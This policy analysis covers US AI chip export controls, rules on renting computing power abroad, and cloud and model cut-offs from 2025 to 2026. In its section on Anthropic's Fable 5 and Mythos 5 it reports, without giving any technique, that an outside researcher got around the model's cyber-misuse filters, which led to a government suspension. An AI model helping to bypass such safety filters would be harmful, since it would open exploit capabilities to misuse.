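Prices help to separate a shortage of money from a shortage of chips. Companies that are short of money buy fewer chips rather than bidding up the price. Chinese buyers paid smugglers a premium for years, and the price of an H200 server tripled in the year to October 2026, so some of them clearly had money but could not find chips. Chinese companies had earlier bought about 1.5 million H20s, at least partly because Washington had banned chips that were nearly seven times as fast. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025),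 from a hawkish Washington think tank, reports that Chinese founders have named export controls as the main constraint on their progress, ahead of money or engineers.

By the second half of 2026, Chinese as well as American restrictions were causing the shortage. Beijing kept H200s that had American licences in Hong Kong. American controls still prevented Chinese companies from buying Blackwells or equipping their factories with the best tools. The rise in H200 prices therefore reflects both governments' restrictions.

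The controls seem to have reduced the quantity of Chinese AI computing more than the quality of the best Chinese models. A developer can gather its best chips for one important training run, rent more abroad and use better algorithms to reduce the computing it needs. Singh reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, was widely seen as narrowing the gap with the leading American models. A shortage of chips is harder to overcome when serving hundreds of millions of users, because each answer uses computing power. Anthropic argues that looser access to chips would bring Chinese laboratories close to the frontier by 2028, though it competes with those laboratories and wants tighter controls. Nobody can say how many months of China's current lag would disappear without the controls, but the evidence from prices makes it likely that some would.

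### Did they speed up China's chip industry?

FDD calls this claim a myth. China set up its national chip fund in 2014 and made chips a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan, years before the restrictions on Huawei. Huawei, Alibaba and Cambricon had all designed AI chips before October 2022. This shows that Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry, but not that it would have succeeded in building one without the restrictions. The market researcher IC Insights estimated that factories in China made 15.9 per cent of the chips the country used in 2020, up from 10.2 per cent in 2010. That was slow progress after a decade of subsidies, and Made in China 2025 had set a target of 70 per cent for 2025.

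The subsidies could not provide customers. According to Bernstein, a research firm, Nvidia still had 66 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2024, despite two rounds of controls. Its share fell to 40 per cent in 2025, the year of the H20 ban, and Bernstein expects it to fall to 8 per cent in 2026. Liang, one of Huawei's less satisfied customers, reportedly told his investors that domestic chips would be a much harder business if Nvidia could sell freely.

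In December 2025, when large H200 imports looked possible, TrendForce expected Chinese chips to take about half of China's market. By August 2026, with almost no H200s arriving, it expected nearly 90 per cent. Chinese engineering cannot have improved that much in eight months, so sales of Chinese chips must depend heavily on whether Nvidia's are available. But it was Beijing that kept the H200s out, so China could have created this protected market without any American controls.

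Before 2022 Beijing let its technology companies buy all the Nvidia processors they wanted, despite already having a plan for self-sufficiency. By September 2024, Bloomberg reported, regulators were urging companies to choose domestic chips over Nvidia's H20. Beijing became much stricter in 2025. Both steps came after the American controls had shown how exposed the companies were, which suggests that the controls changed Beijing's policy as well as its companies' choices. Rising demand for AI may also have contributed, because Beijing has more reason to protect a market worth tens of billions of dollars than the small one of 2020.

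American bans on finished chips gave Huawei customers, while bans on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory limited how many chips it could make. Without the bans on machines and memory, Huawei might have met Liang's order. By offering the H200, Washington relaxed the restriction that helped Chinese chipmakers and kept those that hurt them. This would have been a reasonable way to slow China's chip industry if Beijing had let the chips in.

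Hawkish critics thought the sale would still help China. FDD (2026) argued that limited H200 imports ease China's shortage while it completes its move to domestic chips, and Tang and Tran also expected the H200 to be a temporary bridge. Beijing's behaviour fits this view well. It admitted about 10,000 chips at a time for the companies that most needed them and reserved the rest of the market for Huawei and its rivals. The same limits would now apply to any American offer to sell more, and China would lose only the small number of chips it was willing to accept if the United States refused to sell.

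## Third countries and rented computing, January 2025 to November 2026

ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies were renting more than a third of their computing power abroad at the end of 2025, some of it on chips that they could not legally buy under American law. The US government could stop this only by regulating data centres in countries that were not its adversaries, such as Malaysia and Singapore. The Biden administration tried to limit nearly all such countries at once. The Trump administration dropped that plan, made its own deals with the Gulf states and eventually wrote a narrower rule.

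### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. The rule extended licensing requirements for advanced chips to nearly every country. It also introduced the first controls on the unpublished weights of some of the most advanced models.

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Buyers from the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could get chips almost freely. China, Russia and the other countries under an American arms embargo remained shut out. The middle tier contained everyone else, about 120 countries, including India, Poland, Switzerland, Israel, Brazil, Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states.

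Between 2025 and 2027, a middle-tier country could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. Its government could double this cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. Small orders did not count towards the cap. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025), a single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

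Larger buyers could apply for two kinds of "validated end user" status, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. Universal status let a company from the United States or a close ally build data centres almost anywhere on one authorisation. National status let companies from other countries build in one particular country.

The regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, limited where companies with universal status could put their AI computing power. No more than 25 per cent could be outside the top tier, and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A cloud provider with a million advanced chips could have placed up to 250,000 in the middle tier, including up to 70,000 in Malaysia.

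Middle-tier countries objected to their ranking as much as to the limits on chips. The rule put ten European Union members in the top tier and left out the other seventeen, dividing a single market in which goods are supposed to move freely. The European Commission argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The limits were also tight for any government with large ambitions. Elon Musk's company xAI had already installed 100,000 H100s at one site in Memphis, twice a middle-tier country's three-year allowance.

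American suppliers objected too. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued in February 2025 that the caps would push friendly countries towards Chinese technology. This argument was weak in the short run, since Huawei could not make enough chips for Chinese customers, but stronger over ten years, because a government planning national infrastructure might well prefer a worse supplier that didn't limit its purchases. Supporters of the rule answered, correctly as it turned out, that without caps Chinese companies would move their computing to middle-tier countries.

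On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also notes protests from industry and U.S. partner countries. In the earlier model, the rule put much of the suppliers' foreign growth into C, while denying chips to Poland or Brazil had little value. Buyers also knew that a new president would take office before the compliance date, so they had little reason to expect the caps to be enforced. BIS promised a replacement, which it issued eighteen months later.

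### The Gulf agreements

President Trump was in Riyadh on the day BIS dropped the rule. Nvidia announced there that it would sell 18,000 of its GB300 Blackwell chips to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments presented plans for a data-centre campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts of electricity. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the United Arab Emirates (UAE) could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, would get a fifth of them, and American companies operating in the country would get the rest. The UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

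The Commerce Department was slow to issue the licences. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. At roughly 54,000 TPP a chip, each company's allowance was about 1.9 billion TPP, more than twice what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole middle-tier country over three years without special status.

The agreements gave Washington leverage because it can withhold future chips. A Gulf company that misuses its chips, or passes them to China, can lose its licences, and without new chips its data centres will fall behind within a couple of years. American companies are to run most of the planned capacity, so they will also be able to see who uses it and close accounts. American leverage had already worked before the agreements, when G42 promised to phase out Chinese hardware to keep its access to American technology. Microsoft invested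 $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024.

The Gulf states also gained leverage. They have the land, the electricity and the buildings, and American companies that put their best processors in Abu Dhabi cannot easily take them home. They also have money that AI developers want. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, was one of the first backers of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of data centres in the United States. American firms would lose more from a later cut-off with each gigawatt that opens, so Washington's threat to withhold chips is strongest before they arrive.

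Washington kept control over deliveries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips for the UAE, except for transactions that involve only certain companies the United States has approved in advance.

### Why Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

Export law covers goods, software and technical information that cross borders. When a company in Shanghai rents a processor in Malaysia, the processor stays in Malaysia. BIS had applied this reasoning for years. It advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

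The October 2023 chip rule came closer to covering the practice. It required a license to export advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. A Malaysian subsidiary of Alibaba could not buy H100s, but a Malaysian company could buy them and rent them to Alibaba. The rule did not specify whether chips were "for" the firm that owned them or the firm that used them. According to National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand quickly became some of the largest importers of AI chips, buying well beyond what their own economies seemed to need. Some of the chips were probably on their way to China, but there was less reason to smuggle chips when renting them appeared to be legal.

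The Diffusion Rule would have restricted chip rental in two ways. It would have capped the number of chips in the region, and it would have controlled the weights of the largest models. Customers that train private models on rented chips normally want the weights sent home, and the rule would have made that transfer an export. BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, which removed both limits. At the same time, it published warning signs for exporters, including advice to look closely at data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, but these are much weaker than a ban.

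BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Exporters had become unsure because the Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement into a section that BIS had stopped enforcing.

The guidance let "bona fide operators" of existing data centres keep using and servicing their chips until further notice, provided they were otherwise following the regulations. Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that BIS neither defined "bona fide operators" nor said when the notice might come. An operator with Chinese customers could reasonably read the guidance as permission to continue serving them, and it had six months to sign more Chinese customers.

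The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control access to chips over a network as it controls their export. The House of Representatives passed versions in 2024 and January 2026, but the bill has not become law. BIS lobbied for it, according to WilmerHale, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS then acted without the new statute. It released an interim final rule in mid-November, just before Trump's summit with Xi in Shenzhen. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies seldom say that others wrote their rules, and WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

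The main provision in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a worldwide control on what data centres do with advanced chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same threshold applies to access by companies from other countries under an arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, and by companies from Macau. Officials decide applications case by case, and none of the usual licence exceptions applies.

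A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. TikTok's Singapore office counts because it belongs to ByteDance in Beijing. A Singaporean start-up with a few Chinese shareholders doesn't count automatically, but BIS expects the data centre to check whether Chinese persons directly or indirectly own or control its customers, and to pass enough information to its supplier. BIS added this to catch Chinese companies that spin off a foreign business to escape the rule.

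The control still applies after the chips arrive. BIS treats a change from a permitted to a forbidden use as a transfer of the chip within the country, which needs a licence. So a Thai operator that lawfully bought processors to serve Thai banks must apply for a licence before renting 1,000 of them to Baidu, even though the machines stay where they are and the owner is the same. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that this rule binds whoever possesses the chips, including a company that had no part in the original sale.

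Using an intermediary does little to avoid the rule, which also applies when a data centre's customer is, say, Japanese but uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, takes part in the training, or provides models to a Chinese company. To be safe, a data centre needs to know what its customers' customers are doing. If it can't or won't give its supplier enough information, the regulations presume that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, so a supplier that doesn't ask is worse off than one that asks and gets an answer.

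The one significant exception lets a data centre provide unlimited computing for recommender systems, the programs that rank products or videos for users, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. ByteDance can therefore keep renting chips to choose which TikTok videos to show, provided it doesn't use them for anything else, such as generating videos.

Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to customers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will divert them. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but their suppliers must send BIS a monthly report naming the parties, their parents, the product and the quantity, according to a second National Law Review article (2026). When officials review a licence application for one of the five countries, they consider how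 good its export controls are and how well it cooperates with BIS.

Under the rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" may also face import restrictions, tougher licensing or a downgrade in the American system, and BIS may put foreign firms on the Entity List. Unlike the chip controls on China, this is coercion with a clear demand, since a government can avoid the penalties by policing its own data centres. Washington decides what counts as tolerating evasion.

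The exemption for American firms covers only the five-country licence. WilmerHale finds no exception to the data-centre control for American companies' facilities abroad, so Microsoft's Malaysian data centre must follow the same 12 million TPP limit as a local rival. Data centres inside the United States fall outside the rule because a chip installed there has never left the country. A Chinese company may therefore rent computing in Virginia that it could not rent in Johor. BIS presumably finds American providers easier to supervise, but a foreign operator could fairly suspect that the rule also favours American business. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says Trump has talked about restricting American companies' data centres abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow.

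Shipments already on their way on 19 November are allowed if they arrive by 21 December. To continue, data centres that were already providing "significant" computing to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. Applying by then is not enough. The rule does not define "significant" for this purpose. A data centre that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions", which presumably means it could have trouble buying new chips.

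### What 12 million TPP means in chips

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers without the sparsity shortcut, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It takes 758 H100s, or 95 standard servers, to exceed the limit of 12 million TPP (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96). National Law Review published the same calculation for other chips.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
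|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The faster version of the B200 has the TPP of 40,000 calculated at the start, so 301 of these chips would exceed the limit.

The threshold is low by commercial standards. Renting 758 H100s costs about $13 million a year at $2 an hour per chip, the price DeepSeek assumed in its own accounts. The threshold is also less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule let any middle-tier buyer import annually without a licence, though that allowance never covered Chinese companies.

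The limit isn't low enough to prevent all serious training. On 757 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, DeepSeek's training run for V3 would have taken about five months instead of two. The delay would set a laboratory back, but the laboratory could still train a model like V3 without anyone needing a licence. The latest models need far more computing, so the limit is a real obstacle to training them.

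Customers could also stay below the limit by splitting their work. The limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work between them as a single system, so a company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers without exceeding it. Training one model across those sites would be slow, but the work of running a finished model is easy to divide. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that it is also unclear whether a provider has to add up the chips used by separate Chinese customers. A data centre that rents 100 H100s to each of ten Chinese clients would be over the limit if their use is combined and far below it if not.

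### The dispute over authority and past rentals

BIS itself has said that selling computing capacity is not an export, so it needs some other legal ground for licensing such sales, and Congress has not passed the bill that would supply one. BIS answers that it is regulating the chip. Its regulations have long restricted how buyers may use American goods after delivery, and on this reasoning renting to a Chinese company is one more forbidden use.

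That answer is plausible for new shipments, because a supplier can refuse to ship unless the buyer accepts conditions. It is less convincing for chips that an operator bought before the rule. Calling a change of tenant a "transfer" stretches the word, because the chip stays in the same rack under the same owner. WilmerHale concludes that BIS may lack the authority for parts of the rule. It also notes that BIS did not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would give relief from, which leaves it unclear what offence an operator would commit by doing nothing.

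BIS also claims that some renting was already illegal. It reads the 2023 phrase "for an entity" as covering any case in which a Chinese company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning it uses more than half of the computing. BIS says suppliers that broke this requirement "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past arrangements contestable. National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban had existed for years without anyone noticing.

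The operators have a reasonable defence in the May 2026 guidance, which said they need not stop. BIS can reply that the guidance protected only operators whose other activities were consistent with the regulations, and that renting mainly to Chinese companies was not. Nobody has tested either argument in court. Nvidia seems to have taken the risk seriously before the rule appeared. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 7 November, in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, that the company had told its cloud customers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China, close to the threshold BIS then set.

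The claim about the past is more worrying to other governments and firms than the threshold. A Malaysian company that followed official American advice in 2025 may now have to report itself for doing so. Its lawyers will give less weight to BIS's next reassurance.

### Why Nvidia expected to lose nothing

The rule was a good test of supplier dependence because it hit a business that had grown for years and Nvidia had not written off. Jefferies, an investment bank, forecast that Nvidia would lose $44 billion to $62 billion of revenue. Nvidia expected to lose none, because other buyers were waiting for the same chips. If quarterly sales stay at the $130 billion Nvidia forecast for the coming quarter, Jefferies' range would be a heavy loss, at 8 to 12 per cent of a year's revenue.

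The forecasts differ mainly over what happens to the unsold chips. Suppose customers want 120 chips, 10 of which are for data centres that serve Chinese companies. The effect of the ban then depends on how many chips Nvidia can make.

| Chips Nvidia can make | Sales without the ban | Sales with the ban | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 115 | 115 | 110 | 5 |
| 130 | 120 | 110 | 10 |

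In the first row, manufacturing capacity limits sales, so the ban only changes who gets the chips. In the last row, demand limits sales, so Nvidia permanently loses the revenue from each customer it can't supply. The first row probably describes Nvidia's position in late 2026, because manufacturers still can't make enough high-bandwidth memory or advanced processors to meet demand. Nvidia's Chinese sales have also shrunk to almost nothing while its total revenue has risen.

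This will last only if several conditions hold. The chips must suit other customers, as the B300 does and the H20 did not. Those customers need sites with enough power to run the chips, and an electricity shortage in the United States could stop them from taking more even if they had the money. They must also keep spending. If investment in AI falls, or if memory makers catch up with demand, Nvidia will move down the table and its managers will have a much stronger reason to lobby against the rule.

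Leon, in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*, relays reports that sellers were looking for new buyers for thousands of B300s meant for data centres with Chinese customers. Rents for B300s had fallen about 7 per cent in a month, as Asian operators offered their machines to American customers. The fall is not large enough to show a glut, but it suggests that fewer buyers were waiting than Nvidia implies, unless those buyers wanted to own chips and had no use for rented ones in Asia.

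Nvidia's exposure to Southeast Asia is hard to judge from its accounts. It booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, 72 per cent more than the year before, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, which carries a Financial Times report. But much of that revenue reflects where sales are invoiced, since the subsidiary also records some sales to Taiwan and China.

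Excess demand keeps C low in the earlier model, but this protection depends on the business cycle, and China can wait for a downturn. It also covers only the chipmaker, and not, for example, a data-centre operator in Johor that has borrowed against a ByteDance contract and can't move its building elsewhere.

### Operators, Southeast Asia and Beijing

Nvidia reacted more strictly than the rule required. It told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro, which build its chips into servers, to stop shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. It is unclear whether the halt is temporary while the companies work out how to comply. Sellers also warned smaller cloud providers that they could not buy GPUs if any of the computing went to Chinese clients, according to CNBC's reporting in Leon. The rule permits 757 H100s, but a seller that can't verify a customer's count is safer allowing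 none.

Cloud operators complained mostly about the licences. An executive at one of them told the Financial Times that nobody knew how to apply, although the 90 days had already begun. Aolani, a Singapore-based company, had planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, but bankers have held back about $500 million of credit for the project, and ByteDance may drop the deal. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). The count covers little more than two weeks, and some of the delayed contracts may still go ahead.

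Shares of Southeast Asian data-centre companies fell sharply on 17 November, as Mint's *People react to US AI chip curbs that threaten data centre boom* reported. Analysts think Malaysia has the most to lose, because it gained the most from the building boom. Ming San Soong of Malaysia's MBSB Research expects Malaysian campuses that serve the large American cloud companies to cope, and those that depend on Chinese AI customers or opaque GPU rental arrangements to face long checks. In The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*, Lim Siew Khee of the brokerage CGS International expects slower investment into 2027, particularly in Malaysia and Thailand, though demand from local firms and governments should keep much of the sector going.

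The Malaysian and Singaporean governments had begun to accommodate Washington well before the rule. In July 2025 Malaysia required exporters to get a permit and give 30 days' notice before sending American AI chips on to other countries. Singapore had charged three men with fraud earlier that year over servers that went to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. Both governments now have a direct reason to do more, because American officials consider each country's enforcement when deciding on licences. Open defiance would hurt both countries, because neither has another source of comparable chips.

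Huawei is the obvious alternative supplier. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend processors, but her ministry withdrew the statement within a day or so. Huawei is short of chips at home, so it is unlikely to export many for now. Data-centre operators are more likely to replace Chinese tenants with American and local ones, accept lower rents, or apply for licences they may not get. In news-agency comments that Mint republished, Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, a market research company, expects a severe short-term shortage for Chinese technology companies, but he also calls the loss of remote access a "massive long-term catalyst for decoupling".

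The same rule also hurt countries that have nothing to do with renting computing to China, because it tightened the checks on chip designers who use foreign factories. Holland & Knight notes that designers headquartered in Israel can no longer qualify for the easier of the two approval routes and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

Beijing threatened countermeasures but let its suspension of the mineral bans continue, because it had more to lose from ending the truce. Chinese companies can adapt by leasing computing in the United States while that remains legal, renting many small blocks of chips, or moving more work back to China. SemiAnalysis expects them to train models in China and run them overseas. This reverses the division of labour that Chinese officials had encouraged, but it fits the new rule.

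Training in China would require good chips, and Chinese companies may have more of them than official trade accounts for. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is 750,000 to a million chips. The estimate is above Epoch AI's central figure for smuggled computing but within its range.

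By early December the rule had worked mostly because companies were cautious, and BIS had not yet faced its first deadline. When the 90 days run out in February, BIS will have to decide whether to cut off data centres that missed the deadline, some of which may have applied and still be waiting for an answer. It will also need to know which data centres have Chinese customers. Sellers and operators hold much of that information, and an operator that has lost its best tenants has good reason to describe any remaining Chinese ones as Singaporean.

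## 2025 and 2026: cutting off cloud services and AI models, including to allies

American firms have cut off computing services to Chinese companies. In 2025 and 2026 they also cut off the chief prosecutor of an international court, an Indian oil refiner, part of the Israeli army and, for 18 days, every user of Anthropic's two most capable AI models.

| Who lost access | Who decided | How long | What ended it |
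|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, early 2025 | US sanctions; it is unclear who closed the account | Sanctions still in force in late 2025 | No announced reversal |
| Nayara Energy, India, July 2025 | Microsoft, in response to EU sanctions | About eight days | Microsoft restored service after Nayara sued |
| An Israeli military unit, September 2025 | Microsoft, under its own terms | Open-ended | No announced reversal |
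| Chinese-owned companies worldwide, September 2025 | Anthropic, under its own terms | Open-ended | No announced reversal |
| All users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US order; Anthropic extended it to Americans | 18 days | Commerce Department lifted the order after Anthropic made commitments |

### Four cut-offs in 2025

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister. The sanctions barred Americans from providing Khan with services. In May the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft denied that it had ever suspended its services to the court, but it did not deny that Khan had lost his account or say whether Microsoft or the court's own staff had closed it. The other employees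 kept their software, but in October the court decided to replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, an open-source package backed by the German government.

Nayara Energy lost its Microsoft email and Teams accounts on 22 July 2025, four days after the European Union sanctioned it because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49 per cent of it. Nayara told the Delhi High Court that neither Indian nor American law required Microsoft to act. Microsoft restored the accounts within days, although the EU sanctions stayed in place, so it evidently had some choice about suspending them. Nayara had meanwhile moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider.

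In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit, because Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The Guardian had reported that the unit kept a vast store of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the data and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. A customer cut off by one American provider may be able to switch to another, but all American providers have to obey the same government orders.

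Also in September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms from China and other countries where it doesn't offer its models, wherever those companies operate. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The US government adopted a similar ownership test for its Entity List that month, but Anthropic had acted without a government order.

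### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, in June 2026. Mythos can find and exploit software flaws, so Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations. The public could use Fable, which had filters that blocked such work.

A researcher at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's filters. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who was by then no longer Trump's AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused.

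At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that required a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It still allowed Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

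The two sides still disagree about how serious the flaw was. Sacks said it could make a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the demonstration found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company called the order a misunderstanding but complied with it. One report said officials also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that the claim rests on a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it.

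### A stretched legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, the same instrument that had stopped sales of the H20 chip in 2025. Such a letter binds a single company immediately, without public consultation. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

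Both grounds are weaker than they look. Washington had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, or treated using one over a network as an export. In three opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, BIS had concluded that using cloud software was not an export, and it faced the same difficulty with rented chips. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but the letter covered all foreigners, including Canadians and Danes.

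Rozenshtein nevertheless considers the government's authority plausible. Model weights are the clearest case for control, but customers never receive them, so controlling weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff. The model's answers are a better target because instructions for a cyberattack may themselves be controlled technology. On that reading, the government can ban all foreign use only if the filters fail to stop such answers, and the two sides disputed whether the filters failed.

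No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order and dropped the case when the models became available again, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The case would have been hard to win because the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary law that lets courts review government agencies. A challenger has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

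### Eighteen days

On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped the licence requirement for Mythos at certain "trusted partners" and for Anthropic's foreign employees. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable stayed restricted until Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored both models the next day.

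In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on how to handle them and report malicious use. It also promised to let federal authorities test future models before release, and a source said it had added a safeguard against bypassing Fable's filters. The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back the requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the September successors kept the same division, with Fable 5.1 open to the public and Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted partners.

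This coercion worked, but its target was an American company. Anthropic had strong reasons to settle because it had just filed for a stock market listing, and investors were unlikely to welcome a company whose main product the government could switch off. The government was under pressure too, because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. Foreign customers had no part in the dispute and nothing they could concede to end it, like the carmakers that ran short of chips when China stopped Nexperia's exports.

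For these customers the outage was sudden, and most received no compensation. In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey explain that ordinary plans for a supplier's failure did not help because the law required the withdrawal, so the supplier could not fix it.

### How allied governments read it

The timing was awkward for Washington because the European Commission was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and minerals, and G7 leaders were about to meet in France to discuss AI. The Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier accepted that powerful models needed safeguards but said these should not discriminate against partners. "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe," he said, as quoted in *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner,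 said nobody should hold a "kill switch" to Europe's critical infrastructure, according to *EU-Kommissarin kritisiert US-KI-Exportbeschränkungen* (dts Nachrichtenagentur, 2026).

President Macron of France thought it was good that Washington recognised the dangers of advanced models, but called its response "strictly nationalist". According to Newsday (2026), he warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched off access, and promised more money for French AI. He also looked for a way to deploy the models through trusted partners in allied countries.

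Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate kill switch against Europe or any other ally. He is probably right about the motive, since American customers lost the models too and no official asked Europe for anything. But the first relaxation of the order, on 26 June, supports the European complaint, because the organisations Washington chose to trust were all American. It could easily have included the cyber defence agencies of a few close allies if their access had been a priority.

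### What suppliers earn abroad and what they can promise

American technology companies have a lot to lose from allied distrust. Microsoft earned just under half of its $281.7 billion revenue in the year to June 2025 outside the United States. Alphabet, Google's parent, earned 29 per cent of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. According to Synergy Research Group, Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market in 2024. Their share of the €61 billion market was worth roughly €43 billion, compared with about €9 billion for all European providers together.

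In April 2025, before the Khan story broke, Microsoft responded to these worries by promising European governments that it would go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also promised to keep a backup copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost in court. Amazon went further and opened a separate European cloud, based in Germany, in January 2026. EU residents run it, and Amazon says it can keep working indefinitely if disconnected from the rest of the company.

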